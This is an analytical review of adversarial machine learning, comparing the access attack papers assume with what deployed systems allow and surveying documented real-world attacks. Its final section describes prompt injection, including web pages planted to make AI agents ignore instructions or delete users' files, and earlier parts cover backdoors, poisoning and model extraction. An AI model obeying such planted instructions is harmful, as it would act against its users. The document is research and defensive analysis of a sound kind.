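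- Models may actually be getting harder to jailbreak. He accepts that products are, but puts most of this down to closed systems with many components, and says that every system has still been broken in some way.

The second reply is the most persuasive, since a student needs a first project that can be finished. But that project could be a careful retest of a published defense instead of another small improvement. The team that broke thirteen defenses in 2020 needed no new techniques, so a retest should be within a beginner's reach. It would teach the same skills and be more useful to readers. The obstacle is again novelty, because a retest that confirms the original result gives its author little new to report.

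If closed products have become safer through measures that outsiders can't see, published research will understate that progress. Researchers who are rewarded for publishing will keep working on the parts of these products that they can see.

### Do attacks have to come first?

Others accept that attack papers outnumber defense papers but don't consider this a problem. Zhang considers the argument that researchers must learn how systems fail before they can protect them, and that defenses designed too early will be weak or misleading. Research on attacks can also show that a threat is smaller than earlier papers suggested.

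Zhang replies that this explanation no longer fits adversarial examples, membership inference or model extraction, which researchers have studied for years. If the imbalance belonged to an early phase, it should have shrunk as the field matured. Instead, the number of attack papers rose well above the number of defense papers around 2016, and the gap was largest in 2021.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because the gap between attack and defense papers would widen in a fast-growing field even if incentives stayed constant. For example, a field with 60 attack papers and 50 defense papers a year has a gap of 10. If both numbers grow tenfold, the gap becomes 100, though the ratio is still 1.2. New technology also restarts the early phase of research. Researchers who have studied image classifiers for ten years may still know little about agents that read email and spend money. The argument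 for studying attacks first is reasonable for agents, but much less so for another attack on a standard image classifier. The gap seems to narrow after 2022, but Zhang warns that systematization of knowledge papers (SoKs) haven't had time to cite recent work.

Zhang also considers the argument that researchers have proposed enough defenses but few are usable in practice. A defense may slow a product down, make it less accurate or require new hardware. Another paper would not solve these problems, though money for engineering and maintenance might. Zhang largely accepts this but replies that defenses known only to the company that built them add nothing to shared knowledge, so public work on defenses still needs support.

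The shortage of usable defenses may result from what conferences reward. Raff and colleagues recommend measures to companies such as asking for a credit card or checking random predictions by hand. Many of these measures are useful because they are ordinary, so nobody could present them as new ideas in machine learning. Eykholt and colleagues found that all 31 defenses against evasion in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely available software library, either filter the model's inputs or try to make the model more robust. None monitors the unusual activity that usually comes before an attack, although Eykholt and colleagues think attackers are easy to catch at that stage.

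Supporters of more defense research should worry more about the shortage of usable defenses than about the argument that attacks must come first. If conferences accepted more defenses of the kind they accept now, the ratio of defense papers to attack papers would improve, but companies would be no safer.

### Crowded conferences

The pressure on reviewers has grown. The four leading security conferences together received 3,039 submissions in 2020, according to Soneji and colleagues. For 2026, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy alone received 1,995 in two rounds and accepted 253 (12.7%), according to a reviewer's blog post, *Reviewing at S&P 2026*. The USENIX Security Symposium now limits each author to seven submissions per round. Few researchers could write seven good papers in that time, so a limit this high suggests that some authors had been contributing to many submissions at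 once.

Several people whom Soneji and colleagues interviewed complained that decisions on middling papers were close to random. Authors can exploit this by resubmitting a rejected paper, with few or no changes, to one conference after another until it is accepted. One interviewee declined to blame them, because their jobs may depend on getting papers accepted.

If every submission had an independent 12.7% chance of acceptance, an author who submitted four times would have a 42% chance of at least one acceptance. This rewards people who produce papers quickly. If an attack paper takes half as long as a defense paper, its author gets twice as many chances in the same time, even if reviewers have no preference between the two.

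But finding a real flaw does not guarantee acceptance. *Reviewing at S&P 2026* reports that the conference accepted two of the 20 papers its author reviewed, and that a striking number of the rejected papers had found real vulnerabilities. The post also describes AI as changing how people do this kind of research. If AI makes it easier to find a flaw but no easier to show that none remain, conferences can expect even more attack papers. The same tools could let authors test their own defenses more thoroughly before they submit them.

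### Incentive or correlation?

The number of published papers can't show by itself whether reviewers prefer attacks. It is the product of what authors submit and what reviewers accept:

published attacks / published defenses = (submitted attacks / submitted defenses) × (acceptance rate for attacks / acceptance rate for defenses).

The ratio of 2.10 attack papers to each defense paper at security venues could come from what authors submit or from what reviewers accept. If authors submit 2.1 attack papers for each defense paper, reviewers could be accepting both at the same rate. If authors submit equal numbers and the overall acceptance rate is 12.7%, reviewers would have to accept about 17% of attack papers and 8% of defense papers. Conferences could show which explanation is right by publishing acceptance rates by type of paper, and authors would only need to tick a box when they submit.

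Acceptance rates for attack and defense papers would still not settle whether reviewers favor attacks. Equal rates could hide a strong incentive if researchers expect harsh reviews and never write the defense paper, while a lower rate for defenses could be fair if those papers are worse. In Zhang's data, 123 attack papers and 131 defense papers fall outside the security and AI venues, in preprints and other outlets. This surplus of defenses is consistent with reviewers turning them away, but it is small, and the other outlets have peer review too.

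An experiment would give a clearer answer. An organizer could pair attack and defense papers of similar quality, put the same fault in both, such as a test on only one small model, and have reviewers who didn't know the purpose score them. If the reviewers marked down the defense papers for the fault but overlooked it in the attack papers, that would be direct evidence of the double standard that Eykholt and colleagues describe, though it wouldn't show that the double standard affects what people choose to study.

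To test whether publication rewards shape what is studied, researchers would need to track the effects of a change in a conference's rules. Suppose that one security conference reserved places for defense papers that state their limits honestly, and three similar conferences did not. If defense submissions then rose at the first conference without falling by the same number at the others, the reward would probably be the cause. If those papers also dealt with attackers that companies recognize, the change would have narrowed the gap in realism too. Zhang leaves open which incentives would work.

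## What access papers assume and what attackers have

To reward realism, a conference would have to know which attackers are realistic. Much of the dispute is about access, meaning what an attacker knows about a system, what they can change and how often they can try. Critics of the field say that papers assume attackers have too much access, while supporters of worst-case testing reply that secret details of a system can leak. Several teams have compared the access that papers assume with the access that deployed systems allow.

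### Eighty-eight papers

For their review of the four leading security conferences, Apruzzese and colleagues recorded what each of the 88 papers from 2019 to 2021 tested and on what:

- 89% considered only neural networks.
- 63% used images, and only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion.
- 80% ran their experiments on standard benchmarks.
- 20% tested a real ML system.
- 27% said nothing about costs.

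The first two figures affect how much access an attacker appears to have. An attacker can follow a neural network's gradients. Many companies keep their data in tables and may instead use decision trees, whose output stays constant and then jumps, so it has no useful gradient. An attacker who uploads an image controls every pixel, whereas one who alters network traffic has to keep the connection working. Only about four of the 88 papers covered malware, phishing or intrusion, where defenders face attackers every day.

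Apruzzese and colleagues also found a growing number of papers that restrict the attacker. In one, Nasr and colleagues attacked a network monitor by adding disturbances to live traffic without knowing what the next packets would contain. In another, Nassi and colleagues made real self-driving cars stop by showing them a flat image of a person. They only had to guess correctly that carmakers tune their software to react to human shapes.

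The review leaves out machine learning conferences, where attacks on image classifiers with full access to the weights are common. Including them would probably have made the sample resemble industry even less. The review also ends in 2021, before most companies used language models.

### One label, several attackers

Readers often can't tell from the words "white-box" and "black-box" what access a paper assumes. Apruzzese and colleagues collected definitions from papers on evasion. For Co and colleagues, a white-box attacker has "complete knowledge of the model architecture, parameters, and training data". For Shan and colleagues, a white-box attacker does "not have access to the training data". Hui and colleagues use "gray-box" for almost the same attacker, who knows nearly everything except the training data.

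Definitions of "black-box" differ even more. Co and colleagues give the black-box attacker "no knowledge of the target model and no access to surrogate datasets", while Fnu Suya and co-authors give theirs "pre-trained local models for the same task". Against a malware detector, Suya's attacker could prepare files on a similar detector beforehand, but Co's would have to guess. Both papers could report a "black-box success rate", but comparing the two rates would tell a reader little about which attack is better.

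"Access" is just as ambiguous. One paper says in a single sentence that the attacker has no access to the target model and that the attacker has access to it through an online service. Most papers on query-based attacks say only that the model returns "a probability", without specifying whether the attacker sees one score or all of them.

### What 271 practitioners allow

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked practitioners what outsiders could do with their systems. Between April and July 2023, 271 people who worked directly with AI models or data answered at least part of the questionnaire. The team compared the answers with what researchers assume for the six most studied types of attack. These include backdoor attacks, which plant a pattern during training that later makes the model give the attacker's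 chosen answer, and property inference, which works out a general feature of the training data, such as the share of women in it.

| Attack | What the attacker must be able to do | Systems that let outsiders do it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Reach the training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Reach the training data and submit inputs later | 4.7% |
| Evasion with the weights | See the model and submit inputs | 4.1% |
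| Evasion without the weights | Submit inputs | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Submit chosen inputs and see the outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Submit known records and see the outputs | 37.3% |
| Property inference | See the weights | 4.8% |

Every attack was possible in at least some cases, but full access to the model was rare. The three figures near 35% are best treated as equal, because the team sorted incomplete and overlapping answers separately for each attack. About a quarter of participants skipped at least one of the main questions on access, so the true shares could be somewhat higher. In the most common arrangement, at 32.8%, outsiders could submit inputs and see outputs but nothing else. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access.

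Grosse and colleagues also asked how many queries an outsider could send. They criticize research for concentrating on attacks that need 100 to 1,000 queries, because only 4.8% of participants set a limit in that range. Most systems that accepted queries allowed either fewer than 100 or an unlimited number. But an attack that needs 500 queries can also be run on every system that allows more than 500. The table below therefore gives their figures cumulatively, next to the number of published attacks in each range.

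| Queries the attack needs | Systems that allow enough | Black-box evasion papers | Model stealing papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 29% to 44% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 24% to 29% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 17% to 24% | 1 | 16 |
| Over 100,000 | 16% to 17% | 0 | 10 |

The mismatch is smaller when counted this way. Cutting an attack from 1,000 queries to a few dozen might nearly double the number of systems it could reach, which is a good reason to study attacks that need fewer queries. Attacks that need 1,000 queries are still possible on about a quarter of systems, though many of these systems could block them with a query limit.

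Poisoning papers assume that attackers can change a large share of the training data. Of the 16 that the survey compares with practice, 13 let the attacker change 10% to 30% of the data, and the other three allow even more. Most participants (71.6%) said outsiders could not reach their training data, but some of them collected part of it from public sources, where an outsider could tamper with it first. Among those who said their data was inaccessible, 47.1% used no public data, while 10% took more than three quarters of their data from public sources.

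Grosse and colleagues also overestimate the attacker's access, because they treat the public share of a company's data as the amount an attacker could alter, when it is an upper limit. A company that gets 80% of its data from the web may draw on thousands of sites, and an attacker may control one of them.

The figures may be too strict a standard in some cases, because they exclude employees and clients and cover only the access that practitioners know about. They also count an intern's internal prototype as much as a model on millions of phones. The team found no sign that people who knew more about AI security gave outsiders less access. That suggests access usually depends on what a product needs, so a company could open its model to the public next year without treating that as a security decision.

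### Facebook's four layers

Someone who is allowed to submit inputs may not be able to submit hundreds of them unnoticed. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook handles spam. Suppose a spammer wants to post a pornographic image with a link, and plans to keep altering the image until the content classifier accepts it. The spammer has to get past four layers:

1. **Automation.** Facebook checks whether a script is acting instead of a person. A rapid series of queries is exactly what this layer blocks, so the spammer has to slow down or post by hand.
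2. **Access.** Posting requires an account, and most malicious activity comes from fake or stolen ones. This layer checks whether the poster obtained permission to post legitimately. A spammer who loses accounts along the way has to keep finding new ones.
3. **Activity.** Facebook compares the account's behavior with that of ordinary users, including whom it contacts, what it does and how fast. Posting dozens of near-copies of one picture would stand out.
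4. **Application.** Models at this layer examine the content itself for things such as nudity or hate speech. These are the models that papers usually attack, and Facebook considers them its last line of defense.

The spammer also gets poor feedback. If a post fails, they usually can't tell which layer stopped it. Facebook may ban the user, remove the post, ask for proof that the user is human, or take no immediate action, and the same post can get different responses at different times. The layers share information, so an account that looks slightly suspicious may get a lower limit on its activity. A query-based attack needs to know how the model classified the last image. On Facebook, a spammer could spend days adjusting pixels when the post was blocked because of the account.

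Eykholt and colleagues measured how detectable such queries are. They attacked a classifier of small photographs with a standard black-box method, which needed 63 queries on average. A detector that compared each new image with the last 50 caught the attack in 76 of 100 trials. When the team defended the classifier with adversarial training, the detector caught 87. They then let a gradient-based attacker send harmless images between the suspicious ones. With 35 rounds of these, the detector still caught 75 of 100 attacks, but the team reports that longer gaps let almost all attacks through. An attacker could also spread the queries over several accounts.

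Measures like these make an attack harder without ruling it out. If each of 63 queries carried a 5% chance of losing the account, the spammer would have about a 4% chance of finishing without losing an account, and would lose about three on average. That loss would be manageable for someone who buys fake accounts in bulk, but not for someone who needs to post under their own name.

Facebook's first three layers also do little against a transfer attack. An attacker who prepares the image on their own computer and posts it once from a genuine account leaves no series of queries to detect. Facebook expects most violations that reach the fourth layer to be small in scale and come from real users. Its system therefore gives researchers a strong reason not to assume unlimited queries, but a much weaker reason not to study attacks that need none. The case study gives no success rates, so it doesn't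 show how often spammers get through.

### Access that amounts to a break-in

Some papers assume so much access that an attacker who had it would no longer need the attack. One such paper describes a nurse who hides an improper request for a patient's record from a detector. It argues that attackers can learn a detector's weights through queries. Eykholt and colleagues reply that the nurse would first have to ask for access to the detector, which is suspicious, and then send it many strange requests. If someone in IT helped, that person could bypass the detector anyway, and the attack would be an insider breach that a more robust model would not stop.

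The attack also depended on how much of the access log the attacker knew. With the complete log, the attacker hid the improper request 77% of the time, and the covering requests always went unnoticed. With only part of the log, the attacker hid the improper request 70% of the time, and the covering requests went unnoticed 25% of the time. A nurse whose improper request goes undetected could therefore still be caught because of the covering requests. Even the lower figures assume that the attacker has the weights and that the known part of the log is accurate. The attack paper did not vary either assumption.

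*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) found a similar problem in research on federated learning, which trains one model on data that stays on users' devices. A server sends the current model to a sample of devices. Each device adjusts the model using its own data and returns the change, and the server averages the changes. An attacker who controls some of the devices can make the shared model worse by returning harmful changes.

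Earlier papers on attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy typically assumed that the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of devices. Google's Gboard keyboard, which uses federated learning, has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones. At an estimated $25 for a cheap device, buying them would cost $6.25 billion. Taking over other people's phones would avoid that expense, but the attacker would have to evade antivirus software and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. An attacker with that much control could steal passwords or commit bank fraud instead. An employee of the app's developer might gain control of a double-digit percentage of devices more easily, but would then probably control the server too.

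Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker could realistically feed bad data to at most 0.1% of devices, or break into at most 0.01% and send made-up model updates. For Gboard, that would still be a million phones in the first case and 100,000 in the second. The team then tested what such attackers could do to a server that averages the updates with no defense.

| Data | Accuracy with no attack | Bad data on 0.1% of devices | Made-up changes from 0.01% of devices |
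|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The third column supports the paper's description of plain averaging as highly robust, but the fourth does not, because a company that lost ten points of accuracy would have a serious problem. The paper makes a better case for simple defenses. With existing defenses in place, attackers who controlled 1% of devices lowered accuracy by less than 1% in most settings. Limiting the size of the change any one device can send worked as well as far more elaborate methods.

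Two of the four authors worked at Google, which had the best information about realistic limits and an interest in showing that its system was safe. The limits come from earlier surveys and discussions with experts, not from counting compromised phones. The experiments covered only attacks on overall accuracy, so they don't show whether a small group of devices could plant a backdoor.

### What black-box attackers can learn

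Papers can also assume the wrong kind of access rather than too much of it. In *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) sorted 164 attacks on image classifiers by whether the attacker could send queries, what those queries returned, and how much suitable data the attacker started with. The most common setting allowed no queries but gave the attacker a model trained on data closely matching the target's. In practice, an attacker can probably collect plenty of roughly similar images from the internet but not the target's private training data. The team found no attack designed for someone with plenty of data that only partly matched the target's.

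They found a similar gap between the outputs that papers assume and those that real targets return. Commercial services often report scores for only the most likely labels. Clarifai, for instance, returned scores for at most 200. Only one of the 164 attacks was designed for this case. The other query-based attacks assumed that the attacker would see either every score or just the winning label.

With 10,000 queries, the best attack that used every score succeeded almost every time, while the best that used only the label succeeded 20% of the time. Suya and colleagues adapted a leading attack for a service that returns only the top label and its score. Their version beat the one existing attack of this kind, but it mostly did worse than an attack that ignored the score. An attacker can always ignore extra information, so a well-designed attack with the score should do at least as well. The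 poor results are therefore stronger evidence that researchers had done little work on the problem than that these services are safe.

Researchers can also underestimate attackers by comparing methods that start with different access. In one case, researchers compared their new attack, which used four surrogate models and needed 1,242 queries on average, with an older attack that had no surrogates and needed 2,317. Suya and colleagues gave the older attack the same four models. They first tried images that fooled the surrogates, then sent further queries only for those that failed. This simple combination needed 117 queries on average and always succeeded. A company that had set a limit of 1,000 queries based on the published figure would have been much less safe than it thought.

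Papers also often restrict computing time for no good reason. Researchers usually stop transfer attacks after a fixed number of steps to keep comparisons fair, but a real attacker can leave the computer running. In one test, running an attack for longer raised its success rate from under 20% to nearly 80%, without any new access to the target.

### Models on phones and models to download

Many products give attackers full access because the model is on the customer's own device. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), a study of mobile apps, concluded that white-box attacks are a real threat to such models. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a finding that 41% of apps using machine learning did not protect their models at all. *THEMIS* (2025), which proposes a way to mark models so that owners can recognize stolen copies, reports that earlier studies found most models on devices lacked protection.

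*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) describes a study in which researchers examined more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. It groups the extraction methods into four types: taking the model from the app's files, reading it from the device's memory while it runs, using information leaked through side channels, and studying its answers to queries. Searching the app's files succeeded for about 49% of models, or 34% when the researchers counted identical models only once.

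Converting a model into low-level code makes extraction harder, but a tool called REDLC recovered 18 common models from such code with 99% accuracy. Attacks based on the recovered models reduced the targets' accuracy by 89% on average. Nayan, Guo and colleagues refer to a "gap between research and practice" in the title of their SoK on extracting models from devices, which Zhang cites. Part of this gap is that attackers can have more access than expected, because companies ship models that outsiders can take apart with published tools. In the 2023 survey, 75.5% of practitioners said that outsiders had no access to their model, but any who shipped it inside an app may have been wrong.

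Attackers don't need to extract open-weight models, and the best ones are now close to the best closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each leading open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this measure, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

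These figures may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated forum analysis, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Even with a ten-month gap, open models would be good enough for many products, and an attacker can compute gradients on any open model.

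In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% of participants took a third-party model and trained it further on their own data. If that model is public, an attacker has the original weights but not the adjusted ones, which is more access than a black-box attacker has and less than a white-box attacker has. Attackers can also publish a model with a backdoor in it, which requires no access to the data of the companies that later use it. Only 12 of the 32 backdoor papers that the survey considered had studied companies that adjust an existing model.

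A downloaded copy of a model doesn't reveal the rest of a product, such as the company's instructions to the model or its output filters. But the attacker can practice on the copy for as long as they like, and Facebook's first three layers would not detect this. If the rest of the software is also public, as it is for the driving system OpenPilot, the attacker can practice on nearly the entire product.

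An attacker without a model's weights may do almost as well as one who has them. Apruzzese and colleagues cite Song and Mittal, who found that full access improved membership inference much less than earlier estimates had suggested. Keeping the weights secret therefore protects people's data from this attack less than one might expect from the term "black-box".

Attackers might also pool their access. Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines*, point out that someone searching for an adversarial example usually discards the answers to failed queries, which someone trying to copy the model could use. The two could share costs, or one could sell the answers to the other, as criminals already do with stolen data. The team tested five kinds of cooperation but gives no evidence of a real market in query results. If one appeared, query limits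 per customer would protect less than they seem to. Ten customers with 100 queries each could gather 1,000 answers, enough for 14 of the 40 model stealing attacks in the survey's comparison, while one customer alone would have enough for only about five.

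## What attacks on deployed systems have been documented

A documented attack is a recorded attack on a deployed system by someone with malicious intent, not just evidence that an attacker could reach the model. Few such attacks are on record, and collections of "real-world" attacks often mix them with researchers' demonstrations.

### Eight cases, one clear crime

Raff and colleagues count an attack as real only if the target was a business, government or other organization outside academia that didn't want the attack, and the attacker intended to cause harm or the risk of it. They took most of their cases from ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems maintained by MITRE, a nonprofit research organization. They ended up with eight cases after dropping those that had no detailed account outside ATLAS or relied on human effort alone, and adding some well-known papers presented as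 practical.

| Case | Who was behind it |
|---|---|
| Getting malware past a Cylance detector | Outsiders who told the company |
| Getting spam past a Proofpoint filter | Outsiders who told the company |
| Exposed code and training data of a face recognition service | Outsiders who told the company |
| Copying a translation model | Academics |
| A hat with a printed patch that defeats face recognition | Academics |
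| A sound that fools a voice login | Academics |
| Bing's alleged copying of Google's search results | A competitor, which denied it |
| False invoices to a Chinese government tax office | Criminals |

Only the tax fraud clearly meets both conditions. The criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a face recognition check under other people's names, and obtained $77 million. They showed the system a convincing imitation of the right person, not a pattern that only a model would misclassify. Raff and colleagues think that using fingerprints, or registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key, would have prevented much of the fraud.

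The three cases that outsiders reported are still useful evidence, because a criminal could have exploited the same weaknesses. The Cylance attack used a trick that Lowd and Meek had described for spam filters in 2005. The academic cases are less convincing. The translation attack copied how a service translates between one pair of languages, though the service handles more than 100 languages, and any guard who saw the patch on the hat would know that the wearer was hiding something.

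Leaving out attacks by unaided people removes much of the evidence for the claim, made by critics of the field, that real attackers prefer simple methods. The eight cases suggest that attacks using algorithms are rarely recorded, but they are little help in estimating how often people attack models by hand.

### Phishing pages in July 2022

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the logs of a commercial phishing detector for attacks by criminals. The detector uses several image classifiers to identify logos, compare pages and find login forms, and it sends pages to human analysts when its classification is uncertain. The team limited the search to the 40 websites that phishers imitated most in July 2022. The detector analyzed hundreds of thousands of pages that month, and its classification was uncertain for 9,174 of them.

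Two of the researchers checked the uncertain pages by eye for possible adversarial examples, stopping when they had 100 candidates, after about 4,600 pages. The other pages had confused the detector because they differed greatly from its training data, for instance by showing a new logo. The researchers then identified what had probably confused the detector on each of the 100 pages. Some pages used several tricks, so the counts add up to 147.

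| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Duplicate forms or a grid of images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

None of these tricks requires knowledge of the model. Phishers have used some of them for decades against software that reads text in images. They also had little chance to do anything more elaborate, because to see the detector's verdict they would have to subscribe to the product, visit the phishing page and wait for it to appear on a blocklist.

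The study is good evidence that simple tricks can confuse a commercial detector, but weaker evidence that phishers don't compute gradients. The sample contained only pages that the detector was unsure about. A fully successful attack would make the detector confident that the page was safe, so no analyst would see it. Intent is also hard to judge, since a phisher who leaves out a logo may be evading a detector or may just be careless.

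Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't prove their title's claim, and write that the only way to be completely certain how an attacker made a page would be to ask the attacker. They have published all 100 screenshots, so other researchers can at least check the labels.

### 320 queries in 42 days

The same team obtained data from a 2021 contest in which security enthusiasts acted as phishers. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to change the code without changing how the pages looked. They tried to get every page past seven detectors, each of which returned a probability that the page was phishing. A probability below 0.1 counted as a success. The organizers ranked contestants by how many successes they had and how few queries they used. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors.

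| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3rd | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

The fourth-place attack used 31 times as many queries as the winning attack, but the winning attack seems to have taken a lot of time. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, used their detailed knowledge of web pages and finished on the last day. The third-place contestant worked alone and finished in 12 days. The fourth-place team probably automated its attack and may have done the least work by hand.

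The winners, two people working over 42 days, took 84 person-days and the third-place contestant took 12, which is a ratio of seven rather than the eight that Apruzzese and colleagues report. These totals are upper limits on effort, because nobody recorded the hours worked. Counting from each team's first submission, the winners took 22 person-days and the third-place contestant seven, about three times as long. The exact ratio is unknown, but query counts clearly leave out most of the labor.

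The scoring also affected how people attacked. A public leaderboard showed the third-place result from day 12, so everyone else knew they had to use fewer than 608 queries. The winners said they had considered building copies of the detectors, which takes many queries, until they saw that the leader had needed only 343. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt this account. The score of 343 appeared on day 41, and seven hours later the winners submitted nine pages that already worked. In any case, contestants had a reason to save queries, while a phisher with plenty of accounts might have none. Papers that rank attacks by query count give researchers a similar incentive.

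Simple methods also succeeded in a 2020 malware contest. The best detector from the defense round stopped 77% of the malware submitted in the attack round, and it included a layer meant to catch attackers who learn from repeated queries. The winners of the attack round still got all 50 of their samples past every detector by hiding each one inside another program, and they wrote that their techniques were simple and already known. Neither contest counts as a documented attack, because contestants have no malicious intent, but both suggest that experts who are free to choose a method often choose an easy one.

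### Altered images on Chinese social media

Among these examples, the largest study of criminals attacking image classifiers is *Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019). It examines advertisers who use pornographic pictures to promote banned products on sites that forbid such pictures. The advertisers alter the pictures so that automatic filters miss them.

The team collected 4,042,698 images from Baidu Tieba, a large forum, and Sina Weibo, a microblogging site. Its tool first selected images containing text or QR codes, since an advertisement has to tell buyers where to go. It then examined each person in those images separately and found 4,353 explicit images that had got past at least one of four widely used filters.

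About half of these images (2,130) contained added noise. Many had covered areas (1,517), rotation (1,083) or blurring (829), and fewer had altered colors (160), an overlaid texture (132) or partial transparency (46). The changes were visible, but the pictures still worked as advertisements. Gilmer and colleagues describe attackers like these, who must preserve an image's content but don't need to make their changes subtle.

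Yuan and colleagues report that 35.6% of the images got past all four filters. That figure overstates the advertisers' success, because the team counted only images that had evaded at least one filter. The sites could also act against accounts, as Facebook does. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 accounts that had posted these images. Large operators could keep posting despite such losses. One campaign used 1,314 accounts to post 1,325 altered images, 1,238 of which were versions of the same picture.

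The researchers also searched for gradient-based attacks by looking for images with almost invisible changes that had got past all four filters, and found none. Unlike the phishing study, this one included a check that the tool could detect such images. The researchers created 200 with a standard gradient-based attack on Yahoo's filter, and the tool caught 196.

However, Yuan and colleagues were looking for small changes, and these advertisers had no reason to keep their changes small. An advertiser could compute the most damaging noise and apply it strongly enough for anyone to see, and the resulting image would be among the 2,130 noisy ones. Yuan and colleagues conclude that criminals "likely" rely on a fixed set of distortions. That is plausible given how often the advertisers reused the same pictures, but the search couldn't rule out that some of them computed their noise.

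The thousands of images also come from far fewer advertisers. The team identified 19 campaigns with more than ten images each. Even if these were a random sample and none had used gradients, up to about 15% of all such campaigns could still have used them, at 95% confidence.

### What the databases contain

In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports about harm involving AI. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In slides about the work, the researchers say they found no evidence of a real incident caused by adversarial examples. But a keyword search could easily miss relevant reports, because a journalist writing about a fooled filter may never use either term.

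By March 2026, the database had grown to 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). Many of them have no attacker, because the database accepts any alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system, such as a self-driving car killing a pedestrian or face recognition leading to a wrongful arrest. Contributors can record whether someone caused the harm on purpose, but most leave such fields blank, so nobody can simply count the attacks.

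Researchers who use the database therefore have to sort incidents themselves. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) linked 320 of 1,130 incidents to 47 AI vendors to compare the incidents with the vendors' policies on reporting flaws. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) labeled most of the attack scenarios it took from the database as "traditional", but labeled at least two as white-box adversarial attacks, which would be important exceptions if the attackers were malicious.

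ATLAS is closer to what is needed, because its case studies describe attacks. It started with 13 case studies in June 2021 (MITRE, 2021) and had 33 by September 2025 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, gives a later count of 57. But *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes ATLAS as grounded in both real cases and red-team demonstrations, so not every case study describes a crime.

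Since September 2025, MITRE has graded each technique in its ATLAS collection by the evidence behind it. A grade of "feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that users can now filter the collection by this grade. MITRE also publishes updates monthly and has produced its first rapid-response report on an emerging incident.

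Krawczyk and colleagues cite two analyses with larger figures, one of 500 "adversarial attacks" in a dataset named after ATLAS and the other of 89 "real-world" attack scenarios from ATLAS and the AI Incident Database. The first figure is 15 times the number of case studies ATLAS had in September 2025, so it can't be a count of them. The second draws on a collection that includes demonstrations. Neither should be read as a count of documented attacks.

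### Prompt injection, from papers to websites

The link between research and malicious use is clearer for language models. The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, after Riley Goodside showed that a user's text could make GPT-3 ignore its developer's instructions. In February 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document. Both forms work because the model receives instructions and outside text as one undivided sequence (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining prompt injection*).

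Researchers keep demonstrating attacks on commercial products. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported in July that four teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days. One target was Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. These demonstrations show that the products were vulnerable, but the teams had no malicious intent.

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive of billions of public web pages. According to SecurityWeek, the company searched for known patterns, then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false alarms. False alarms were common because research papers, blog posts and security articles quote the prompts Google was looking for.

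The remaining pages included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, search engine optimization, helpful guidance for agents and some malicious attacks. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as finding mostly individual website owners who seemed to be experimenting or joking. Some pages told an agent to delete all the files on its user's computer, but Google thought such a simple attack was unlikely to work.

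Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but the percentage alone doesn't show how many there were, since a rise from 25 pages to 33 would also be 32%. Google saw no significant number of advanced attacks, such as the data-stealing prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* (2026) quotes Google's conclusion that attackers "have yet not productionized this research at scale".

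The search left out social media, which Google is studying separately, and private emails and documents, which aren't in an archive of public pages. It looked for known patterns, so it could have missed new kinds of attack. Most importantly, Google counted the attacks people had planted but didn't count how many agents fell for them.

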